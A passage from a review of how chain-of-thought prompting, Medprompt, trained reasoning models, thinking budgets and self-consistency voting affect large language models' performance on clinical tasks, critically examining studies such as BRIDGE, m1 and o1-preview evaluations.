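(Some changes differ slightly from the differences between the rounded scores.) The average loss was a little over two points. The small version of MedGemma, which lost 5.7 points on Indian exam questions in Sadanandan and Behzadan's test, lost only 0.9 here. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so some of the smaller losses could be due to chance. But chance can't plausibly explain losses in 82 of 95 models, even though many of the models are closely related.

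The wording of the prompts doesn't seem to explain the result either. Wu and colleagues wrote four more pairs of prompts, including one that told the model to reason like a clinical expert, and tried them on four large models. Chain-of-thought prompting did worse in every case, by 1.2 to 3.4 points.

They also conclude that chain-of-thought prompting harms stronger models less. The strongest fifth of models lost an average of 5.8% of their direct-answering score, and the weakest fifth lost 9.9%. But the strongest models started with much higher scores, so their loss was a smaller percentage even though it was similar in points, about 2.4 compared with about 1.9 for the weakest. The percentages are therefore poor evidence that better models will stop being harmed.

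### Four analyses of the loss

Wu and colleagues looked for the cause in the reasoning traces, starting with their length in four models. For each model and task, they sorted the cases by the number of words in the trace, split them into ten equal groups, and compared the two prompts within each group. GPT-4o's relative loss grew from roughly 5% in the groups with short traces to 15% in the groups with long traces. For MeLLaMA-70B, a medical model, it grew from about 5% to 22%.

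Case difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern. Longer traces often belong to harder cases, but direct answering was tested on the same cases and its scores fell much less. Still, nobody assigned the lengths at random, and reasoning that has gone wrong may produce both a longer trace and a wrong answer. To find out whether length itself lowers accuracy, researchers would have to set it themselves, as Zhan and colleagues did on exam questions.

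The next analysis measured how closely the reasoning kept to the note. A program called cTAKES extracted the medical concepts from each note and each trace. If $C_x$ is the set of concepts in the note and $C_r$ the set in the trace, the two measures are:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_r \cup C_x|} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_x|}$$

If a note contains ten concepts and the trace contains eight, six of which are also in the note, the overlap is 6/12, or 50%, and the coverage is 6/10, or 60%. A trace with many conditions that are not in the note has low overlap even if it covers the whole note.

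As either measure rose, scores improved and the loss from chain-of-thought prompting shrank. Part of the improvement must reflect easier cases, because direct answering also scored higher on them, even though it produces no reasoning that could follow the note. The shrinking loss is more informative because it suggests that reasoning does less harm when it stays close to the patient's findings, although this too is only a correlation.

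Wu and colleagues then compared the wording of traces that led to right and wrong answers, leaving out words that appeared in the note. Wrong traces contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count and "pft" for pulmonary function test, while right ones contained more names of diseases and treatments. They infer that models handle numbers and abbreviations badly, but the difference in wording may instead reflect the task. A model extracting drug doses will write many numbers whether or not its answer is right, so if dose extraction is a hard task, numbers will be common in wrong traces.

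Finally, they used OpenAI's o3 model to look for three kinds of error in the reasoning of four models. A hallucination is a claim that the note doesn't support or that is medically false. An omission is a missing fact that the task requires. Incompleteness means the reasoning breaks off or doesn't justify the answer. This analysis covered three hospital-record datasets, one for predicting deaths and two for diagnosis.

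| Error in the reasoning | MeLLaMA-70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 27.5% | 25.4% | 23.1% | 7.7% |
| Omission | 87.8% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Incompleteness | 96.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Wu and colleagues name hallucination and omission as the main failures, but almost all the omissions came from MeLLaMA, which seldom produced a complete argument. Omission was rare in the three better, general-purpose models, whose main problem was hallucination. A clinician who reviewed the judgements found cases where a model had treated a past condition as current, the same mistake a model could make with the old clot in the invented note.

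The clinician agreed with o3 on at least 97% of the errors it flagged in a sample of 200, but that figure doesn't measure how many errors o3 missed. The table also doesn't show how many of these errors led to a wrong answer. It can't show that writing out the reasoning caused them either, because a model that answers directly may misread the same fact without leaving any sign of it.

### How many of the tasks are diagnosis

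Judging by their names and descriptions, only three of the 87 tasks clearly require a diagnosis, and all three use hospital records from MIMIC-IV. A few others come close, such as identifying strokes from brain-scan reports, but even with those the share is probably below a tenth. Five tasks involve only finding names and other identifying details, usually so that a hospital can remove them. Roughly 25 more involve picking out items such as drugs, symptoms and side effects. At least nine involve assigning codes or standard terms, and about ten involve writing a summary or answering a patient's question. The rest include judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and predicting how long a patient will stay in hospital.

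Most of these tasks need careful reading and few inferences. A model listing the drugs in a discharge note, for example, gains little from discussing them first. The result fits the earlier finding that chain-of-thought prompting tends to fail on questions that mostly test recall, but it is weak evidence about whether such prompting helps with diagnosis.

The scoring could also favour direct answering. For extraction tasks, the main score is an event-level F1, which combines the share of real items the model found with the share of its items that were real. An item counts only if all its details are right, so a model that gives a drug and its dose but omits the frequency listed in the note gets no credit for that item. Summaries and free-text answers are scored with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases they share with a reference text. "The patient has pneumonia" and "findings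 indicate a lung infection" mean nearly the same thing but would score close to zero against each other.

Neither score penalises reasoning directly, because Wu and colleagues scored only the final answer. But a model that has just written several paragraphs may be less likely to return to the required format. When a program couldn't read an answer, *BRIDGE* replaced it with a random label on classification tasks and treated it as blank on extraction and writing tasks. The loss in the main comparison therefore includes formatting errors as well as errors of understanding. Wu and colleagues were aware of this problem to some extent, since they limited the concept analysis to models that gave a readable answer at least 90% of the time with chain-of-thought prompting.

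BRIDGE also tested few-shot prompting on the same tasks, and the results suggest how much format and definitions matter. Five randomly chosen examples with answers but no reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 44.2 to 52.6 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 43.8 to 55.5. These gains are several times larger than the typical loss from chain-of-thought prompting, and extraction tasks benefited substantially. The examples can't have taught the models much medicine. More likely, they showed the models what counts as an item and how to write it down, which an instruction to reason doesn't do.

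Wu and colleagues don't report separate results for the two prompts on the diagnostic tasks, which would settle much of this question. Their error analysis shows that models made false statements while reasoning about diagnoses from hospital records, but not whether those models would have diagnosed more patients correctly by answering directly.

### One patient, five decisions

Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, looked more directly at clinical decisions, using 36 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They split each work-up into up to five stages: differential diagnosis, immediate steps, choice of tests, final diagnosis and treatment. At each stage, the model chose from a list of options, often with several correct answers. It also received the correct answers to every earlier stage, so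 a mistake in the differential couldn't affect the choice of tests.

They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, first with a basic prompt. All three got the final diagnosis right almost every time, which isn't surprising because they had already been given the correct differential and the test results. The models did worst at choosing tests, which requires weighing what each test might reveal before seeing the result.

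Chai and Zomorrodi then applied Medprompt, which had raised GPT-4's exam scores by combining solved examples, reasoning written by the model itself, and voting across shuffled answer options. They used three examples and three orderings of the options, and left out the final diagnosis stage because scores there had almost no room to improve. For choosing tests, GPT-4o's score rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, Llama's rose by 17.9 percentage points and Gemini's by 13.5. But GPT-4o's score for differential diagnosis fell from 71.1% to 56.0%, and treatment scores fell for most of the models.

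These large changes were measured on very few cases. There were 36 cases with a differential-diagnosis question, 31 with a treatment question, 21 with a question about tests and only 10 with one about immediate steps. About 30% of the cases at each stage served as examples, which left roughly 15 for evaluating the choice of tests. With 15 cases, moving three from no credit to full credit would raise the score by 20 percentage points. Chai and Zomorrodi report that few of their comparisons were statistically significant.

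The scoring makes the gain harder to interpret. A model's score was the share of correct options it selected, so a model that picked three of five correct tests got 60% however many wrong ones it also picked, and one that selected every option would get 100%. GPT-4o may have become better at choosing tests, or it may have started ordering more of them, which in a hospital costs money and leads to false alarms. Chai and Zomorrodi's supplementary file includes measures that penalise wrong selections, but the headline figures don't.

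The test set may also be biased against Medprompt. Chai and Zomorrodi had each model reason through the cases step by step to build a pool of solved examples. Cases the model answered correctly could go into the pool, and those it got wrong went into the test set. This removes cases that suit chain-of-thought reasoning from the test set. Suppose that direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting each solve 60 of 100 cases, and that both solve 40 of the same ones. If 30 of the cases that chain-of-thought prompting solved become examples, direct answering will also have solved about 20 of them. Of the 70 left for testing, chain-of-thought prompting solves 30 (43%) and direct answering solves 40 (57%), although the two methods did equally well on the full 100.

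The real bias was probably smaller than in this example, because Medprompt does more than ask for reasoning and the scoring gave partial credit. But the bias could account for part of GPT-4o's 15-point fall on differential diagnosis. It would probably matter less for choosing tests, because models rarely got the whole answer right there, and when there were too few solved cases, Chai and Zomorrodi gave the model the correct answer and had it write an explanation. The way they chose examples could therefore have exaggerated the contrast between the two stages.

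The study also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because it always added reasoning, examples and voting together. In one variant, Chai and Zomorrodi picked the examples at random. Using similar cases instead didn't consistently improve results, although Gemini got better at choosing tests only with similar cases. They switched off Gemini's built-in thinking to make it comparable with the other two models, so its results don't show what Medprompt adds to a model that reasons by default.

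### Deciding whether to see a doctor

Kopka and Feufel's *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (April 2026) tested prompts for deciding whether symptoms need medical care at all, which comes before any work-up. The test cases were 45 descriptions that ordinary people had posted on a website where doctors answer questions. One person, for example, had felt pain near the chest at night that worsened with breathing and then disappeared. Two physicians agreed on the right advice for each case, which was emergency care for 2, a non-urgent appointment for 30 and self-care for 13.

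With the default prompt, the model only had to give one of these three answers. The other two prompts were based on psychological research into how people decide under uncertainty. The "recognition-primed" prompt had the model check whether the case resembled a typical one, recall the usual decision, imagine carrying it out and revise it if it wouldn't work. The "data-frame" prompt had the model form an interpretation, look for details that didn't fit and compare alternatives. Ten OpenAI models answered every case ten times with each prompt, giving 13,500 answers.

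| Model | Default | Recognition-primed | Data-frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 64.4% | 72.7% | 72.4% |
| o3 | 70.7% | 75.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 70.7% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.0% | 53.1% | 51.8% |
| All ten models | 63.3% | 67.6% | 66.7% |

Almost all of the overall gain came from self-care cases. With the default prompt, the models classified only 13.4% of these correctly and usually advised seeing a doctor instead. The recognition-primed prompt raised that share to 29.8% and the data-frame prompt to 24.6%, while accuracy on non-urgent cases stayed at about 82%.

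In some models, that stable average combines gains on some cases with losses on others. With the recognition-primed prompt, GPT-4.1 went from no correct self-care answers to 57 out of 130, but gave 20 fewer correct answers out of 300 on non-urgent cases. With the data-frame prompt, it also got 4 of its 20 answers on the two emergency cases wrong, having made no mistakes on them before. Two cases are far too few to estimate a risk, as Kopka and Feufel acknowledge. Still, accuracy counts a needless appointment and a missed emergency as equal errors, although a missed emergency can do a patient far more harm.

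The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of answers, because they all concern the same 45 cases. The recognition-primed prompt raised average accuracy on 18 cases and lowered it on 13, a split that chance could easily produce. The median gain was 18 percentage points and the median loss was 5, so the prompt probably did help on these cases, but it is less certain that it would help on new ones.

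Kopka and Feufel argue that their prompts do more than make the models reason, because models that reason by default improved too. That is a fair point, but they didn't test an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, so their results don't show whether the psychological theories add anything to a plain instruction to think step by step.

Prompting barely improved GPT-5.2, the newest model Kopka and Feufel tested. With every prompt, it recommended self-care in almost none of the cases that called for it. They suggest that this version tends to recommend professional care and that prompting doesn't change this. A prompt that corrects one model's bias may therefore have no effect on its successor.

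### Why the effects differ

Elaborate prompts worked best where the models' default answers were poor and the task required weighing several possibilities, as in choosing tests or recognising a minor complaint. They worked less well for extracting facts from notes, where there is little to weigh. This roughly fits the idea that written reasoning helps when a question takes several inferences. Differential diagnosis fits less well, because it also takes several inferences, yet GPT-4o got worse at it with elaborate prompts.

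Room for improvement is a simpler explanation, since a score of 31% has more room to rise and less to fall than one of 71%, but a low starting score doesn't produce a gain by itself. The models in Wu and colleagues' study scored below 45 out of 100 with direct answering, and chain-of-thought prompting made most of them worse. Hassanein and colleagues' study of mouth lesions also found the improvement on the easiest cases.

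Another possibility is that the successful prompts changed the kind of answer the models gave rather than how well they reasoned. Medprompt's examples show how many tests the MSD Manual usually expects. The care-seeking prompts may simply have made models more willing to recommend staying at home, much as the "quiz" hint pushed radiology models towards rare diseases. Wu and colleagues' prompts asked for reasoning without examples or any such push, and scores fell. This explanation fits more of the results than the others do. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o did worse at differential diagnosis even with examples, but the selection of test cases might.

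Researchers could separate these explanations by running the diagnostic tasks in BRIDGE with the same solved examples in both conditions, adding the reasoning in only one. They would also need to count both wrong and correct selections, and to obtain the final answer with a separate prompt so that long reasoning didn't lower scores through formatting errors.

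## Reasoning models, which learn to think step by step in training

Those studies mostly prompted ordinary models to reason. Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, developers have also trained models to reason before they answer, whether or not the prompt tells them to. These reasoning models do much better on medical cases than their predecessors, but most of the evidence compares one model with another. In the few studies that varied only how much the same model reasoned, large models gained from nothing to about ten points, and small models gained more.

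### Asking for reasoning and training for it

A chain-of-thought prompt changes the text a model receives but not its weights. The model therefore writes the kind of explanation that was common in its training data, and those explanations often go straight to a conclusion. Training a model to reason step by step does change its weights, and so changes the reasoning it tends to write. Before it starts its answer, a reasoning model will typically consider a diagnosis, look for findings that don't fit, and go back to consider another.

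Many recent models can work either way. *HyperThink* (2026) defines the two modes by what the response depends on. In thinking mode, the model takes the question *q*, generates a reasoning trace *c*, and then generates a response *r* from both. In non-thinking mode, it generates the response from the question alone:

$$\text{thinking:}\;\; c \sim p(\cdot \mid q),\;\; r \sim p(\cdot \mid q, c) \qquad\quad \text{non-thinking:}\;\; r \sim p(\cdot \mid q)$$

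Users can turn thinking off with a setting, or by giving the model an empty reasoning trace so that it goes straight to the response. Researchers can therefore test the same weights on the same cases with and without reasoning.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that models with both thinking and non-thinking modes only partly stop reasoning when thinking is off. On problems from a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 11,394 tokens with thinking on and 4,062 with it off. Comparing a model with thinking on and off can therefore understate what reasoning contributes, unless the prompt limits the response to a letter or a few words.

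### How reinforcement learning produces long traces

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to a score for its output, which for reasoning models usually comes from checking the final answer. Developers start with an ordinary language model and a large collection of problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes several traces for one problem, and a program scores each trace 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then changes the weights to make the tokens in the successful traces slightly more likely and those in the failed ones slightly less likely. It repeats this over many thousands of problems.

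In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, the size of each adjustment depends on how a trace did compared with the others for the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for trace *i*. If two of eight traces reach the right answer, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful trace gets a value of +1.73 and each failed one −0.58, so each of the rare successes has more influence than each failure. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

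Although this reward does not depend on length, the traces grow, probably because the model reaches the right answer more often when it rechecks a step or drops a bad approach, so training makes those habits more common. The reward also does not depend on the quality of the steps. If faulty reasoning leads to the right choice on a question with four options, training reinforces that reasoning too.

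This method suits diagnosis less well than arithmetic. A program can check the letter of a multiple-choice answer but can't easily judge a differential of eight conditions. Some developers use the method to fine-tune models on medical questions, but general reasoning models learn much of their reasoning on other subjects. It takes experiments to find out whether this training helps with patients.

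### What training adds to a prompt

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, compared prompting and training in the same ordinary model, Qwen2.5. They tested it with direct answering, with a chain-of-thought prompt, and after training it on written reasoning. The training used imitation, which takes less compute than reinforcement learning. They had DeepSeek-R1 reason through medical exam questions that Qwen2.5 had got wrong, kept the traces that ended in the right answer, and trained Qwen2.5 to reproduce them. The version with 32 billion parameters was trained on only 1,000 traces.

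| Question set | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought prompt | Trained on traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medbullets (four options) | 60.4% | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.9% | 14.6% | 25.5% |
| MedQA | 75.3% | 74.9% | 83.5% |
| MedMCQA | 64.8% | 64.3% | 67.3% |
| PubMedQA | 68.0% | 68.9% | 77.6% |
| Average of ten sets | 60.7% | 61.0% | 68.2% |

The prompt made almost no difference, while training added more than seven points. A smaller, seven-billion-parameter version scored 51.3% when answering directly, 53.4% with the prompt, 57.8% after training on 1,000 traces and 60.3% after training on about 23,000.

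The gains were largest on Medbullets and MedXpertQA, where most questions mainly test reasoning, and small on MedMCQA, where few do. PubMedQA doesn't fit this pattern, but Thapa and colleagues found some of its questions in m1's training data, so the gain there is suspect.

A model can't learn much medicine from 1,000 examples, so the result is good evidence that it learned a better way of reasoning. But it may also have learned what exam questions look like and how to answer them. To rule this out, researchers would have to train another copy of the model on the same 1,000 questions and answers without the reasoning.

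### Thinking on and off in larger models

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model built from Google's Gemma 4. Before medical training, thinking raised Gemma 4's score by 0.85 points on HealthBench Hard and 4.05 points on HealthBench Professional, two sets of health conversations that graders mark against a list of criteria. After medical training, the gaps were 9.61 and 8.98 points. By then, however, the developers had trained the thinking and non-thinking versions separately, so these gaps compare two separately trained versions of the model. The wider gaps may mean that the thinking version learned more from the medical training.

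Thinking helped even less with medical images. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL with thinking on and off. The models answered questions about scans and described what the images showed. Most gains were marginal, and Gemini's score on open questions fell by a relative 1.3%. Thinking also made the answers less repeatable. When Hong and colleagues asked each yes-or-no question three times, the share answered the same way every time dropped by 8.8% for Gemini and 0.84% for Seed. Many of these tasks depend on seeing the image correctly, and a model that has misread a scan can't correct the error by reasoning longer.

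Some models let users choose a level of reasoning effort instead of turning reasoning on or off. *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of GPT-5 on the same 260 questions about eye disease from a paywalled collection.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 95.4% | 96.5% |
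| GPT-5-mini | 92.7% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 82.3% | 83.1% |

For the full model, the difference between low and high effort is four questions, which could easily be chance. For the smallest model, it is 15 questions. Antaki and colleagues also tried a "minimal" setting on 26 questions, but dropped it after all three models did worst with it. That sample is small, but the result suggests that going from almost no reasoning to a little may matter more than going from a little to a lot.

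The full GPT-5 had little room to improve on those questions. It had much more room on *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a set of difficult scans, but it scored 25% at low and medium reasoning effort and only 26% at high, while the average response time rose from 10.5 seconds to 65.6.

### Where more thinking stops helping

A thinking budget is a limit on the number of tokens in the reasoning trace. Some models accept a budget as a setting. For others, researchers cut the trace off at the limit and have the model answer from what it has written so far. They can also lengthen a trace by replacing the marker that ends it with a word such as "Wait", so that the model continues.

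*Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest medical test of thinking budgets. It tested Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models of many sizes on 15 sets of 200 multiple-choice questions, with budgets of 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens and with no limit. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 256 tokens and slowly after 512. Thinking improved the smaller models by 15% to 20% and the larger ones by 5% to 10%. Neurology questions needed longer reasoning traces than questions about the heart.

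Bi and colleagues summarise the results in a formula, in which *T* is the budget in tokens, *M* is the model's size in billions of parameters and α is about 0.08:

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \ln(T+1) + \beta \ln(M) + \gamma$$

The formula can't be right as printed. It implies that the first 256 tokens add 0.08 × ln 257, or 44 percentage points, which is more than twice the largest gain Bi and colleagues report. The general shape, a fast rise and then a plateau, is more believable than the formula's numbers. The baseline for DeepSeek-R1 is also somewhat artificial, because Bi and colleagues deleted the reasoning traces that such models always write in normal use.

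One of their cases shows how a long trace can help. A 39-year-old woman had suffered eight months of numbness and weakness that began in her feet. Tests showed diabetes, a common cause of nerve damage, and an abnormal antibody protein in her blood. With no limit on length, the largest Qwen3 model wrote more than 2,400 words, going back and forth between the two causes. It eventually concluded that diabetes was unlikely, because her doctors had found it only two months earlier, and correctly chose the protein as the cause.

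The same model had also chosen the protein, the correct answer, without any thinking. With budgets of 256 and 512 tokens, its responses also included wrong options, but at 1,024 it again chose only the protein. A single case is weak evidence, but a token limit may do harm if it stops the model while it is still comparing options.

Huang and colleagues put the useful limit for their trained models much higher, at about 4,000 tokens. They warn in the abstract that accuracy may fall beyond that limit, but in the results they describe gains that level off. Few of their training traces were longer than 3,000 tokens, so the models had hardly been trained on traces as long as the limit. The best token budget for medical questions probably depends on how long a model's traces normally are.

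Forcing the models to keep reasoning by adding "Wait" barely helped either. On a question about which artery stops fused kidneys from rising to their normal position before birth, the model first gave the right answer, the inferior mesenteric artery, but changed it when forced to reconsider. Huang and colleagues argue that medicine differs from mathematics here, because a model can find an error in a calculation by redoing it but will usually repeat a false fact it has learned about anatomy.

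### o1-preview, GPT-4 and physicians

Comparisons of a reasoning model with an older one show much larger gains. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview the MedQA questions with a simple prompt and no examples. It scored 96.0%, against 90.2% for GPT-4 with the full Medprompt procedure. It also scored 98.2% on questions from the 2024 Japanese licensing exam, which took place after its training data cutoff, so memory of the answers can't explain that result.

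But o1-preview differs from GPT-4 in more than its reasoning. Developers also improve each new model's training data, size and general training, and any of these can raise its score. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 26.3 points on the MedXpertQA questions that test reasoning and by 25.3 points on those that test understanding. These similar gains hint that other improvements contributed, because trained reasoning alone should have raised scores clearly more on the reasoning questions.

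The same problem affects the best-known study of a reasoning model in medicine, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). In that study, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis for 78.3% of 143 *New England Journal of Medicine* case records. The team also repeated several experiments that earlier researchers had run with GPT-4 and physicians.

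| Experiment | Cases | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal case records: exact or very close diagnosis listed | 70 | 88.6% | 72.9% | not in this comparison |
| Written reasoning: perfect scores | 20 | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 72 (in training) |
| Treatment and next steps: median score | 5 | 89% | 42% | 34% (41% with GPT-4's help) |
| Unpublished diagnostic cases: median score | 6 | 97% | 92% | 74% (76% with GPT-4's help) |

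o1-preview did better than GPT-4 on 17 of the journal cases and worse on five. Its diagnostic accuracy was 73.5% on cases published after its training data ended and 79.8% on earlier ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team also asked it which test to order next in 136 of the cases, and two physicians judged its choice correct in 87.5%.

The second row measures how well a write-up documents the reasoning behind a diagnosis, which suits a model trained to reason in writing. On the same cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the physicians at listing the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss. Its lead on treatment decisions is very large but comes from five cases. GPT-4 already scored so high on the six unpublished cases that there was little room for improvement, and none of the differences was significant.

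In another experiment, the model estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result, the calculation that Bayes' rule describes. Brodeur and colleagues compared its estimates for five cases with those of 553 clinicians. The model did about as well as GPT-4 and was clearly better in only one case, about poor blood supply to the heart. This is surprising if reinforcement learning on mathematics improves medical reasoning in general, because estimating these probabilities is the most mathematical of the tasks.

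The last experiment used the unedited records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The full o1 model, GPT-4o and two senior physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had produced them.

| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
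| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Overall, o1 also did better than GPT-4o, which is a fairer comparison than GPT-4 because it is similar in age to o1. The records and diagnoses were real, so the result is encouraging after Wu and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting worsened performance on clinical text. But the comparison can't separate the effect of trained reasoning from the models' other differences, because the team didn't have a version of o1 with its reasoning switched off.

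### Twenty-one models on whole work-ups

In a larger comparison, published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 general-purpose models, several of them reasoning models, on 29 standard cases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the models received each case in stages, and medical students scored each stage against the MSD Manual. Mass General Brigham, which led the study, reports that all 21 models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once they had all the information. But 2 Minute Medicine reports that every model had a failure rate above 80% on differential diagnosis.

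The models' differentials are weaker than their final diagnoses, but a failure rate of 80% doesn't mean that the lists are mostly wrong, because an answer counted as a failure unless it was completely correct. If a question has eight options to accept or reject, and a model judges each correctly 80% of the time with independent errors, it gets the whole list right only 17% of the time. When Chai and Zomorrodi gave partial credit on similar cases, GPT-4o scored 71.1%.

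The study combines five skills into one score. HealthDay (2026) describes it as the area of a polygon with one corner for each skill, so weakness in one skill lowers the total. Technology Networks reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 64%, while Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for highest, at 78%. If the score is simply the share of the largest possible area, a model equally accurate in all five skills would need about 80% accuracy in each to score 64% and about 88% to score 78%. The gap in accuracy would then be closer to eight points than 14.

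Reasoning models scored higher than the others, but the improvement across the whole work-up was modest. They also tended to be newer, and newer models generally did better, so the full gap between the lowest and highest scores is only a rough upper limit on what their trained reasoning contributed.

### Rare blood diseases

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 158 unpublished admission records from a hospital in Chengdu. Each patient had one of nine rare blood diseases, and each model listed ten possible diagnoses per case. The reasoning model o1-preview did best, listing the correct disease in 70.3% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, came second. This again compares different models, but it is evidence that the lead of reasoning models isn't limited to published cases.

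The second part of the study tested whether the model's reasoning helps physicians. Twenty-eight physicians each diagnosed five of the cases, first alone, then after seeing a list of ten diagnoses from o1, and finally after reading the model's reasoning. The list improved their scores significantly, mainly for physicians who weren't blood specialists. The reasoning added no significant further gain, though a study of 28 physicians could have missed a small one. When the correct disease was missing from the list, physicians rarely improved, and reading the reasoning didn't help them notice the omission.

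### Whether prompts still help a reasoning model

Nori and colleagues also tested the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview, one at a time. Solved examples, which had helped GPT-4, lowered o1-preview's MedQA score and had no effect or did harm on most other question sets. A more detailed task description helped slightly. Asking each question several times with the answer options reordered, then taking a vote, helped on every set but multiplied the cost. They estimate that running all 1,273 MedQA questions cost about $5 for GPT-4o with examples (88% correct), $50 for GPT-4o with Medprompt (92%), and $500 for o1-preview with five votes (96%).

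OpenAI advises against adding chain-of-thought instructions for o1, because the model reasons without them. However, Nori and colleagues found that a prompt's wording could still change how much it reasoned. One prompt described an emergency and demanded a quick answer, while another told the model to take as much time as it needed. With the second prompt, o1-preview used more reasoning tokens and was generally more accurate. Part of the difference in accuracy may be because the first prompt made answers worse, not because the second made them better. In newer models, the effort setting controls the amount of reasoning more directly.

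Researchers can also prompt a model to check its answer in a separate step. In June 2026, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, tested this on 106 psychiatric teaching cases. They asked each model about the diagnoses it had listed, two at a time, to find out whether the patient needed both. The check could only remove diagnoses. They tested it on an ordinary model and a reasoning model from each of two companies.

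| Model | Correct diagnoses, as a share of those given | Same, after the check | Wrong diagnoses removed | Right diagnoses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 53% | 63% | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 64% | 36 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 63% | 67% | 19 | 6 |
| o3-pro (reasoning) | 76% | 78% | 8 | 9 |

Sarma and colleagues conclude that trained reasoning and prompted checking both make the lists more accurate, and that checking can still be worthwhile in a reasoning model. They found no significant sign that either made the other less useful, but warn that the study may have been too small to detect this. The counts suggest that it was, because the check removed 18 wrong diagnoses for every right one in Gemini 2.5 Flash but slightly more right diagnoses than wrong ones in o3-pro. The study tests the check fairly by comparing each model with and without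 it. It can't isolate the effect of trained reasoning in the same way, because GPT-4.1 and o3-pro are different models, as are the two versions of Gemini.

Telling a reasoning model to think step by step helps even less, and in Wu and colleagues' test on clinical text, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse when given that instruction. Other kinds of prompts can still help. Kopka and Feufel's decision-making prompts improved o3's results, but not GPT-5.2's.

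## Self-consistency: sampling several answers and taking a vote

Most of the techniques so far use one answer per case, but a model can name different conditions for the same patient on different runs. Self-consistency collects several of these answers and returns the most common one. In 2022 it raised Flan-PaLM's MedQA score by seven points, but recent studies have mostly measured gains of about two points or less. Voting can remove errors that vary from run to run, but if a model tends towards the same wrong diagnosis, voting makes that diagnosis more likely to be the final answer.

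### How the vote works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the technique for arithmetic and commonsense questions. A program sends the same chain-of-thought prompt to the model *N* times, at a temperature above zero so that the reasoning varies. It extracts the final answer from each response, discards the reasoning, and returns the answer that occurs most often:

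$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer from sample *i*, and the term in the sum is 1 if that answer is *a* and 0 otherwise. If the answers from five samples about a breathless patient are pulmonary embolism three times, pneumonia once and asthma once, the program returns pulmonary embolism.

With 40 samples, the vote raised PaLM's score on the GSM8K word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples, because the gains level off quickly. Giving more weight to responses to which the model assigned a higher probability made almost no difference (74.1%), because right and wrong responses had similar probabilities.

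The reasoning matters even though the program throws it away. A model can reach an answer *a* to question *q* through many different reasoning traces *r*, and the answer's total probability is the sum over all of them:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

At temperature zero, the model follows a single reasoning trace, which may go wrong even if most of the others would have led to the right answer. Voting over many samples estimates each answer's total probability across all traces. When the model answers a multiple-choice question directly, without a reasoning trace, the most common letter across many samples is the most probable letter. The model would already have given that letter at temperature zero, so voting should add very little.

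### When a vote helps and when it hurts

Suppose a case has one right answer and one wrong answer, and each sample is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. For an odd number of votes, the chance that the majority is right is:

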